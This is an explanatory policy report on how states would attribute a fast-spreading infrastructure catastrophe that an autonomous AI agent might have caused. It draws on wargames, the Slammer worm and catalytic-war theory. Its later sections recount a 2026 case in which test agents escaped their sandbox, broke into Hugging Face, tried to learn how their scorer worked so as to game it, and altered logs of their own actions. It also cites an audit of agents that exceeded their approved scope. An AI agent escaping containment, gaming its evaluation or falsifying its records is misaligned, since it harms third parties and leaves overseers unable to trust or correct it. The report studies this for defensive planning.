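# Attributing a fast-moving global catastrophe when an AI system may be the cause

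## What would states have to find out, and how long would they have?

Attribution means establishing what caused an event and who is responsible for it. Governments do this after cyberattacks, after police seize smuggled nuclear material, and after disease outbreaks whose origin is in doubt. AI systems that act with little supervision make this harder, because one could now cause a failure that spreads across borders without anyone telling it to. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so the evidence on how states would attribute one comes from exercises such as one run by the research organisation RAND, from smaller incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and from the older fields of nuclear forensics, cyber attribution and outbreak investigation.

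Suppose that between six and nine one morning the control systems of power stations fail in three countries. By ten, a port in a fourth country has lost the use of its cranes, and a water utility in a fifth is working its valves by hand. Nobody claims responsibility. The ministers who meet at noon need answers to five questions:

1. Is this one event or several?
2. Is it natural, accidental or deliberate?
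3. Was an AI agent acting?
4. Who built, ran or stole that system?
5. Did anyone intend the result?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions on computers or machines over many steps, with little or no human direction.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. By lunchtime, engineers might find the same malformed command in the logs of every failed plant and conclude that the failures are one event, but still not know whether the command came from a faulty software update or an attacker. If they then trace it to a stolen maintenance password, they would know that there was a break-in but not whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, because both can leave the same line in the log. Even with proof that it was an AI agent, they would still have to find out where the agent came from. A company in one country may have trained the model, a firm in another may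 have been running it, and a criminal group in a third may have taken it over.

States that identified the operator would still have to find out whether it intended what the agent did. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 public incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents produced or attempted effects outside the scope their operators had approved. Developers disclosed many of these themselves, so nobody had to ask whose agent it was. In six incidents the agent had a task it could not complete within its limits, and in thirteen it carried on instead of stopping. In 20 of the 22, the surrounding systems allowed the out-of-scope action to take effect. Bouke interprets this as persistent agents meeting permissive boundaries. These cases are easier to attribute than a deliberate attack would be, because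 an operator who had ordered an attack would not publish a report on it.

The incidents are also hard to classify using the old categories of natural, accidental and deliberate. When an agent enters someone else's system, the entry looks like a deliberate break-in to the system's owner and an accident to the agent's operator. Both can be right, so it helps to ask separately whether an intruder was at work and whether any person wanted the outcome.

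### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of those who run it and control is hard to regain. A stolen model that obeys its thieves does not qualify, even if the developer can do little about it. Official definitions vary widely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A 2025 US Senate bill uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Bouke's incidents seem to meet the Senate bill's definition but fall well short of the report's.

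Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared these and other definitions and found no consensus. They propose three degrees, which depend on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
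- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

If an AI agent caused the failures on the hypothetical morning, and its operators could not readily stop it, the event would probably be a bounded case. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions lead to false alarms. In a crisis, two governments could also read the same logs and disagree in good faith about whether an AI system was out of control.

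Agreement on that point would not settle who was to blame either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that range from accidental to intentional and involve one AI system or many. Someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous system, knowing that nobody could direct it afterwards. The system would then be out of control, but the person who released it would still be responsible for doing so.

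In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. The Singapore document repeated that judgement in August. The February assessment predates a series of incidents disclosed between May and September 2026. Bouke recounts that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI called the largest of these an early warning of loss of human control. A government facing the hypothetical catastrophe could not rule out an AI agent as the cause based on an assessment several months old.

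It is especially hard to find out who ran an open-weight model, an AI model whose numerical parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. No provider holds a record of its use, so investigators might recognise the model and know its developer at once, yet have no customer account to look up. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a sustainable-development institute's summary of the international report, notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed models.

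### Technical, political and public attribution

"Attribution" covers three activities that different people carry out. Technical attribution relies on physical or digital evidence, such as debris, genomes or logs. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a party responsible, whether or not it says so in public. Public attribution is naming the responsible party openly, with or without the evidence.

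Tracing an attack, deciding who was responsible and proving it to others can have different results within a single afternoon. Engineers at the failed power stations might trace the commands to a server in a neighbouring country and get no further. Their government might decide that the neighbour's intelligence service was behind the attack, based on an intercepted call that the engineers never hear about, and tell only the neighbour's ambassador. Or it might accuse the neighbour on television without presenting any evidence. Logs and code can help a great deal in establishing whether the failures are connected and whether an agent was involved. They are less useful for establishing what anyone wanted, so a government has to rely more on what it knows about people and their orders for that.

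Whoever makes the judgement also has to convey how sure they are. US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something happened or will happen. The directive assigns percentage ranges to seven phrases, such as 20–45% for "unlikely", 55–80% for "likely", 80–95% for "very likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain". Confidence is the strength of the judgement itself, usually stated as low, moderate or high, and it reflects the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic that connects them to the conclusion, and the analysts' grasp of the subject.

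Analysts are not allowed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A noon briefing might therefore read: "It is very likely that the failures share one cause. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on logs from two of the nine plants." A minister might order drastic action on the evidence of two plants after hearing only "very likely", or wrongly conclude that a common cause is improbable after hearing only "low confidence".

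The directive gives percentages for likelihood but does not define low, moderate or high confidence. A research paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used these levels inconsistently as a result. If agencies within one government differ over what "moderate" means, allies comparing assessments in a crisis can hardly assume that they agree. The directive is more helpful on speed. Analysis must arrive in time for its readers to act, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. They can give a low-confidence answer at noon and change it by evening, provided they explain the change.

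### Why the time is short

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) drew on a working group of AI companies, researchers and policy experts, which stressed that loss of control may emerge gradually, as models gain influence over economic and social decisions. Investigators would then have months. But the paper also warns that AI systems operate faster than people can respond, so at the worst levels of risk there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the damage. This warning is a judgement about future systems, not a measurement. The best source on a measured case of spread at machine speed is more than twenty years old and does not involve AI.

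Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that the company had patched about six months earlier. The 376-byte program fitted into a single network packet, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double.

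The Slammer worm needed seventeen doublings to grow from one infected machine to more than 75,000, the low estimate of its total. At 8.5 seconds each, they would take under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm clogged the networks it was travelling through. It still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Slammer carried no destructive payload, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

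John Kristoff, then a university network operator, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that private groups of network engineers described the traffic at once and advised blocking port 1434, the numbered channel that the worm used. But according to Security Boulevard's *I'm still bitter about Slammer* (2023), most intrusion-detection products had no entry for the worm and reported only a flood of packets, so many people mistook it for a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to knock machines offline with junk traffic.

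Within an hour, many sites were blocking port 1434. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because nearly every susceptible machine was already infected. The defenders were lucky that little important traffic used that port, since blocking one that the web depends on might have done more harm than the worm. They were also lucky that Slammer kept producing conspicuous traffic for hours. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped after ten minutes, just identifying the attack would have taken hours or days.

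Nobody has identified who wrote the Slammer worm. Much of the code came from a published exploit, and it contained no comments or variable names that might have hinted at the author's native language. The researchers' monitors covered too little of the internet to find the first infected machine, so they could not trace the worm back from its release point. Four days after the outbreak, *INTERNET ATTACKER* (2003), a short news item, noted a resemblance to a worm that a Chinese hacker group had launched in 2001, but said it was impossible to tell whether the same people were responsible. A government under pressure could easily have made more of that resemblance. *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?* (Naraine, 2008) reported that David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw, saw two coding styles in the worm and suspected two authors. Specialists could tell almost at once that the outages were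 connected, but who built the worm and what they wanted are still unknown.

Power stations and ports are less alike than thousands of copies of one database program, so a slower spread is a fairer assumption for the hypothetical morning. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Ten systems have failed when the investigation begins, and the number doubles every hour. In one column, this growth continues without limit. In the other, only 100,000 systems are vulnerable, so growth slows as fewer of them are left to fail.

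| Length of investigation | Growth without limit | Systems affected, no limit | Systems affected, 100,000 vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 4-fold | 40 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 256-fold | 2,560 | about 2,500 |
| 24 hours | about 16.8 million-fold | about 168 million | nearly all |

If states take eight hours to reach an answer instead of two, roughly 64 times as many systems will have failed. In the limited case, half of the 100,000 systems have failed a little after hour thirteen, and by hour seventeen the share has passed 90%, which Slammer reached in ten minutes. An answer that arrives after a full day may still help states decide how to respond to whoever was responsible, but it is too late to protect the systems.

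The arithmetic assumes that every system is equally important and that the doubling time is constant. In a real event, some systems would matter more than others and the doubling time would change. The arithmetic also assumes that nothing slows the spread until the investigators finish, which is too pessimistic. In 2003, network operators put up filters without knowing who had written the worm.

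## What depends on the answer, and what can be done without it?

Blocking a port does not require a suspect, but in a larger crisis governments would also have to make decisions that require one, such as where to send the navy, which countries to ask for help and whom to name in public. The most detailed public account of how officials might make those decisions comes from an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

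### One attack, three incompatible responses

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world otherwise much like the real one.

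In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and an invented intelligence assessment described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. These agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

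What the players recommended depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** The attack would be an act of war. The United States should respond assertively and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI agent.** The United States should cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

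Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government rushing forces towards Taiwan can hardly expect Beijing to help it secure the world's networks. If the United States wrongly blamed China for the work of a rogue agent, it would risk a war and lose the partner it most needed to contain the agent. In all four runs, players called cooperation with China vital once they knew the cause, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing that predated the crisis.

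Some possible causes do not fit neatly into this list. If an agent had escaped from a Chinese company, the United States might hold China partly responsible and still need its help. The players seem to have recognised this, since they asked for ways to identify an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. That is worrying, because a government would know least about both further attacks and the culprit in the first hours.

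The exercise was run only four times, with 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely, from eleven officials and no analysts in one run to one official and eleven analysts in another. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Everyone played an American official, so the exercise could not test how China would react to a mobilisation or to a request for help. A later exercise in the same series, on an AI-generated virus, was larger, with ten runs and 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, also titled *Infinite Potential*).

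A bigger problem is that the organisers told players the cause at the start of the second turn, without having them examine any logs or question any witnesses. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people in these roles would badly want to know who did it, but no evidence that anyone could find out within a week. Smith and colleagues suggest letting players analyse and attribute the attack in future runs. It would also help to know how many players favoured action against China in the first turn, since the second turn revealed that this would have been a mistake, but the published results do not include that number.

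### Acting on a guess

Three war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, provide more evidence on what people do while attribution is in dispute. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes the games, in which experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. The scenarios did not involve AI agents. At the end of each game, the researchers asked the players whether the country was at war.

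| Suspect | Target | Deaths | Attribution | Players who said "at war" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Electricity grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Security firms disagree | 6 of 10 |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, one private security firm had high confidence that the Russian government was behind the attack. Another blamed politically motivated hackers, possibly based in Romania. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects US signals intelligence, had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to name Russia and start retaliating anyway, because they feared delay would invite further attacks. Others doubted that allies would support the use of force on such weak evidence.

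The evidence was only a little better in the China game, where US agencies had low confidence that the attackers were based in China. But the players argued less about it, because China was blockading Taiwan at the time. The word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11. Political context is legitimate evidence, since a state about to invade its neighbour has a reason to distract the neighbour's allies. But anyone who wanted to frame China would pick the same moment, and an AI accident could happen then by coincidence.

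These games cannot show how much attribution matters by itself, because the number of deaths, the strength of the evidence and the suspect's military power all changed from one game to the next, and any of them could explain the votes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run 30 to 40 games to separate the effects. A more important limitation for AI is that the obvious suspect was guilty in all three scripts, so players who wanted to act early never faced the consequences of being wrong.

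The players did not ask about the attacker's intent either, and when the researchers raised it, most said that it did not matter. Harding's testimony to a House subcommittee, *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* (2026), recommends a similar approach as policy, with the United States announcing that it assumes destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This might deter states that rely on ambiguity to avoid punishment. But the rule is dangerous for attacks by AI agents, because a government that presumed intent could retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered. In many of the incidents that Bouke audited, an agent exceeded its limits without being told to.

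In a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, a possible accident came to look more like an attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence about a potential loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference, and then a hint that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at intellectual work in general). Some participants represented China, which none of RAND's players did. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this. The published account is short and does not record what the teams decided, so it is mostly useful as an example of how an investigation could go wrong.

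An attacker may also create the confusion on purpose, to gain time while the target works out who attacked it. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reported on a Taiwan crisis game that CSIS ran in July 2026 with members and staff of two House committees. An AI agent played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the game showed how China could slow an American mobilisation by combining long-standing access to US systems with selective disruption and manipulated data, while keeping its actions ambiguous.

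### Catalytic war

Strategists have worried for more than sixty years that a third party could set two powers fighting, which they call catalytic war. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) gave the idea an early theoretical treatment. The third party carries out a real or apparent attack on one power in a way that leads the victim to blame the other. It might use a false flag, which is evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's work. The victim then retaliates against an innocent rival, and the rival strikes back.

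Many experts considered the idea unworkable during the Cold War. One reason to doubt it is that a nuclear attack is hard to disguise. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics mean nobody could expect to get away with one. It also warns that AI might change this, through sophisticated cyberattacks, biological weapons that take effect only after a long delay, or disinformation that hides the perpetrator.

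Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that setting off such a chain of retaliation is becoming a plausible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon. A group that could never build a bomb might be able to provoke someone who already has one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) gives the example of a limited conventional war between two nuclear-armed states, in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapon and directs it at targets that both sides had so far spared. The state under attack might reasonably conclude that its enemy had decided to escalate.

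The closest real case was much less dramatic. In 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts that Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction. A denial was enough because the threat had never been made and nobody had been hurt. A denial would be much less convincing after an attack that had killed people, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

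Catalytic war in the original sense requires someone who wants the two powers to fight. An AI agent could provoke the same war without that aim, for instance by breaking into a power grid from servers in a rival state while pursuing an unrelated task. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the broader point that victims of stealthy attacks might mistakenly retaliate against uninvolved third parties.

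How likely this is remains contested. The methods that contained Cold War crises relied on channels rivals had built over decades, and on having hours rather than seconds to decide. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how smaller wars draw in great powers, doubts that those methods would work as well in conflicts involving AI. But it also notes that AI may help with crisis management as much as it hinders it, and that deniability can slow escalation, since a government that is unsure who attacked it has a good excuse not to retaliate.

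How sure a government should be before it acts against a suspect depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose, for illustration, that mobilising against an innocent China would do nine times as much harm as failing to mobilise against a guilty one. Mobilisation is then worthwhile only if the probability that China is guilty exceeds 90%, because at 90% the expected harm of holding back (0.9 × 1) equals that of mobilising (0.1 × 9). If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, a finding that China was "likely" responsible (55–80%) would justify mobilisation in the second case but not in the first. In a real crisis, ministers who agreed about the evidence could still disagree about the relative harm of the two mistakes, and better forensics would not resolve that disagreement.

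### No-regret actions

Some steps do not require a suspect at all. RAND's players looked for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whoever or whatever caused the event, and named three kinds:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

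An action can make sense for every possible cause and still be harmful. Planning how to stop a fleet of delivery robots costs almost nothing, but isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, even if it turns out to have had no part in the catastrophe. So a government needs to ask separately whether the case for an action depends on what caused the catastrophe and how much harm the action would do if it proved unnecessary.

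Many of the cheapest measures have to be in place before the crisis. RAND's players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run they also asked for secure communications, since a rogue agent like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system. Without secure communications, a government would have trouble isolating a data centre and even more trouble contacting Beijing.

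Most published preparedness plans aim to get ready without knowing the exact threat. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which includes loss of control among its three scenarios, borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning for this reason. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers define how they would escalate a warning, practise doing so, and prepare fast and flexible containment measures, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, which is a strong argument for isolating suspicious systems early.

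*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the response in more detail. It covers only catastrophic incidents, which it divides into two types. In an accidental incident, systems interact in ways that people can no longer oversee, as when many AI agents compete for the same resources faster than anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for these incidents, meaning automatic interventions that are prepared in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Cutting the links between the systems should end the problem. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever people do. Gruetzemacher recommends responding with a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, through network shutdowns, to turning off power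 and industrial production.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework but argues that the response should work even when they perform badly. This is only partly convincing, because someone has to decide which type of incident is under way. A circuit-breaker that resets itself after an hour might be fine after an accident, but it would give an adversarial agent its access back. Gruetzemacher's own rule for adversarial cases is to eliminate the threat before relaxing containment. While the cause is unknown, it is safer to use circuit-breakers early and to reconnect systems only after checking them.

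Governments have made little of this binding. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government draw up contingency plans for AI risks so it could act faster. The government's AI Action Plan proposes a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the plan's security measures as entirely voluntary.

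### The cost of disconnecting

The obvious way to stop an AI agent is to take away the computers, networks and electricity it needs, but people need them too. In the CSIS game about Russia, the deaths resulted from a loss of electricity that left homes unheated, limited hospital services and delayed ambulances. A government that turned off the grid as a precaution would inflict the same harm on its own population. The damage would also spread, because disruption in one system can cascade into others, as RAND notes in a study of attacks on infrastructure.

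The most extreme proposals would affect the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" as if they were viable. The pulse usually comes from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, so other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of an attack. A country that tried this without first explaining to its rivals what had caused the catastrophe could start the war that careful attribution is supposed to prevent.

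Most governments may be unable to carry out even a national shutdown. In every run of the RAND exercise, players doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too general to be much help in deciding which machines to disconnect. Private companies own most of the relevant machines, and many robots come from abroad, so the government would also need foreign manufacturers to cooperate.

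Targeted isolation is much less disruptive. Engineers can cut a machine's network connection to stop it from infecting others, but leave it running to preserve its memory for investigators. RAND's players wanted to capture and study copies of the AI model, and a hasty shutdown could make this harder. Engineers can also reconnect the machine within hours if it turns out to be clean, provided operators know how to run the plant by hand in the meantime.

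The harm done by waiting also matters. On the hypothetical morning, each hour of delay in containing the failures would double their number. Delaying retaliation would do less harm, because retaliation does not restore any power stations, and a strike on the right culprit next week will deter future attacks nearly as well as a strike today. The table below sorts the main actions on this basis.

| Action | Does it depend on the culprit? | Cost if it was unnecessary | When to act |
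| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthen defences, switch to trusted communications | No | Low | At once |
| Isolate machines that show signs of compromise | No | Moderate, reversible | At once |
| Ask other governments what they are seeing | No | Low | At once |
| Put forces on defensive alert | Partly | A rival may see it as preparation for war | Early, with an explanation |
| Shut down a power grid or national network | No | Very high, possibly many deaths | Only if the spread threatens greater harm |
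| Accuse a state in public or impose sanctions | Yes | High, hard to take back | After attribution |
| Mobilise against a suspect or retaliate by force | Yes | War with an innocent state | After attribution |

Defensive alerts are the hardest measure to classify as dependent on knowing the cause or not. RAND's players worried that China or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and wanted ways to deter this without assuming that the state had caused the catastrophe. A modest alert might work, but if forces moved towards the Taiwan Strait, Beijing could hardly distinguish deterrence from the pre-emptive mobilisation that players favoured when they thought China was responsible. It would help to tell Beijing what the alert is for and to keep the forces close to home.

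Whether to shut down a grid depends on how fast the failures are spreading and whether a shutdown would stop them. Knowing who built the agent would not answer either question. Officials could also ask the public to help without knowing who built it. In two of RAND's runs, players disagreed about whether citizens should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some compared this to civil defence, while others warned that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Officials could tell people to unplug a particular model of robot as soon as engineers had evidence that it was unsafe, whoever was controlling it.

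Legal limits on using force against a suspect aside, accusations and military action should wait for attribution. Waiting may do less harm than ministers fear. In the CSIS game about Russia, several ministers wanted to retaliate in cyberspace the same day. A player with cyber expertise replied that the United States had no such attack ready and would probably need weeks to prepare one. Investigators could use that time to check whether Russia was the right target.

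## How have attacks by AI agents been traced so far?

None of those games tested the check itself, because the organisers had chosen the culprit in advance. The best evidence of how such a check works in practice comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. For a week after the intrusion ended, neither Hugging Face nor the agents' owner knew whose agents they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, and broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset and login credentials they had found on the open internet.

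| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which later recovers about 17,600 of their actions. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. It does not know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff link it to a security test and begin stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. |
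| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face has already done so, and the two companies realise that they may be investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible. |

### An AI agent without a known owner

Hugging Face recognised that its attacker was an autonomous AI system well before anyone knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments and seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The company suggested that the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an open-weight one without restrictions.

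Both guesses were wrong. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that only OpenAI could use, and nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who relied on the two guesses would have looked for a criminal or a spy and had no reason to suspect a laboratory running a test.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried that it might be one of the victims. If a government had asked OpenAI that day whether its models were responsible, the company would probably have said no and believed it. A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence when the operator of an AI agent may not know what the agent has been doing.

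OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing their findings. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI realised that it was responsible when it learned that the credentials it wanted revoked were already invalid. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is more cautious. It states that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which made it possible that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at another company where the agents had been storing files. OpenAI had independently found the same account.

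Together, these matches are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Two different attackers can have the same means of access, and an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted a server name. Planting matching traces inside OpenAI's own systems too would have been far harder. Once the companies knew that the two incidents were a single event, they also knew whose agents had caused it.

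The investigators were lucky to get that far by 20 July. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure had set off the alert on 19 July, and the company describes this attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the credentials.

It took eleven days from the first action that Hugging Face recovered to identify the agent's owner, including four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack. But OpenAI made the connection less than a day and a half after its alert.

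### Reading the attack logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, so it used AI. It first tried commercial models hosted on their developers' servers, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Opus and Fable, from the AI company Anthropic.

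The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. Most of the delay in attribution came from waiting for the owner to notice. The refusals probably added little, since Hugging Face reports that AI did in hours what would usually take days. But an unexpected refusal could matter a lot to a government with only hours to spare, and Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run before an incident.

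Some of the best evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting reconstruction at length. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, sorted into about 6,280 groups. The actions span four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour.

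That outside machine belonged to a bystander, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. The agents used accounts on four services during the incident. Anyone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would have reached a bystander first. After reports that the agents had reached Modal's systems, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that they had compromised only a program the customer was running there, not Modal's own infrastructure. In a crisis, such an error could put the wrong company or country under suspicion for the first few hours.

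### Where the accounts differed

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called the attack paths in the two companies' first public accounts materially different. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes all three, so the accounts seem to have differed because each company had looked at the attack from its own side.

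They also left different impressions of who had found the attack. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Both claims are accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had spotted the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The August report shows that when the alert came in, nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

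The accounts also differ on some dates. Willison puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the main intrusion on 11 July. These differences are harmless here, but two governments that suspected each other might treat a one-day discrepancy as evidence of lying.

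Investigators have disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in July. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, later examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended. They also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

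The first explanation was roughly right but wrong about the agents' goal. Correcting it took six weeks and access to records that only OpenAI held. OpenAI commissioned the review and restricted it to the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out both the earlier warnings and the company's response.

METR and Redwood also found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. The agents did this to fool the scorer, not to mislead investigators or frame anyone, but an altered log is unreliable whatever the motive. There was plenty of other material to compare in this case, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Investigators in another case may not have the agents' reasoning to check an altered log against.

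### Warnings since May

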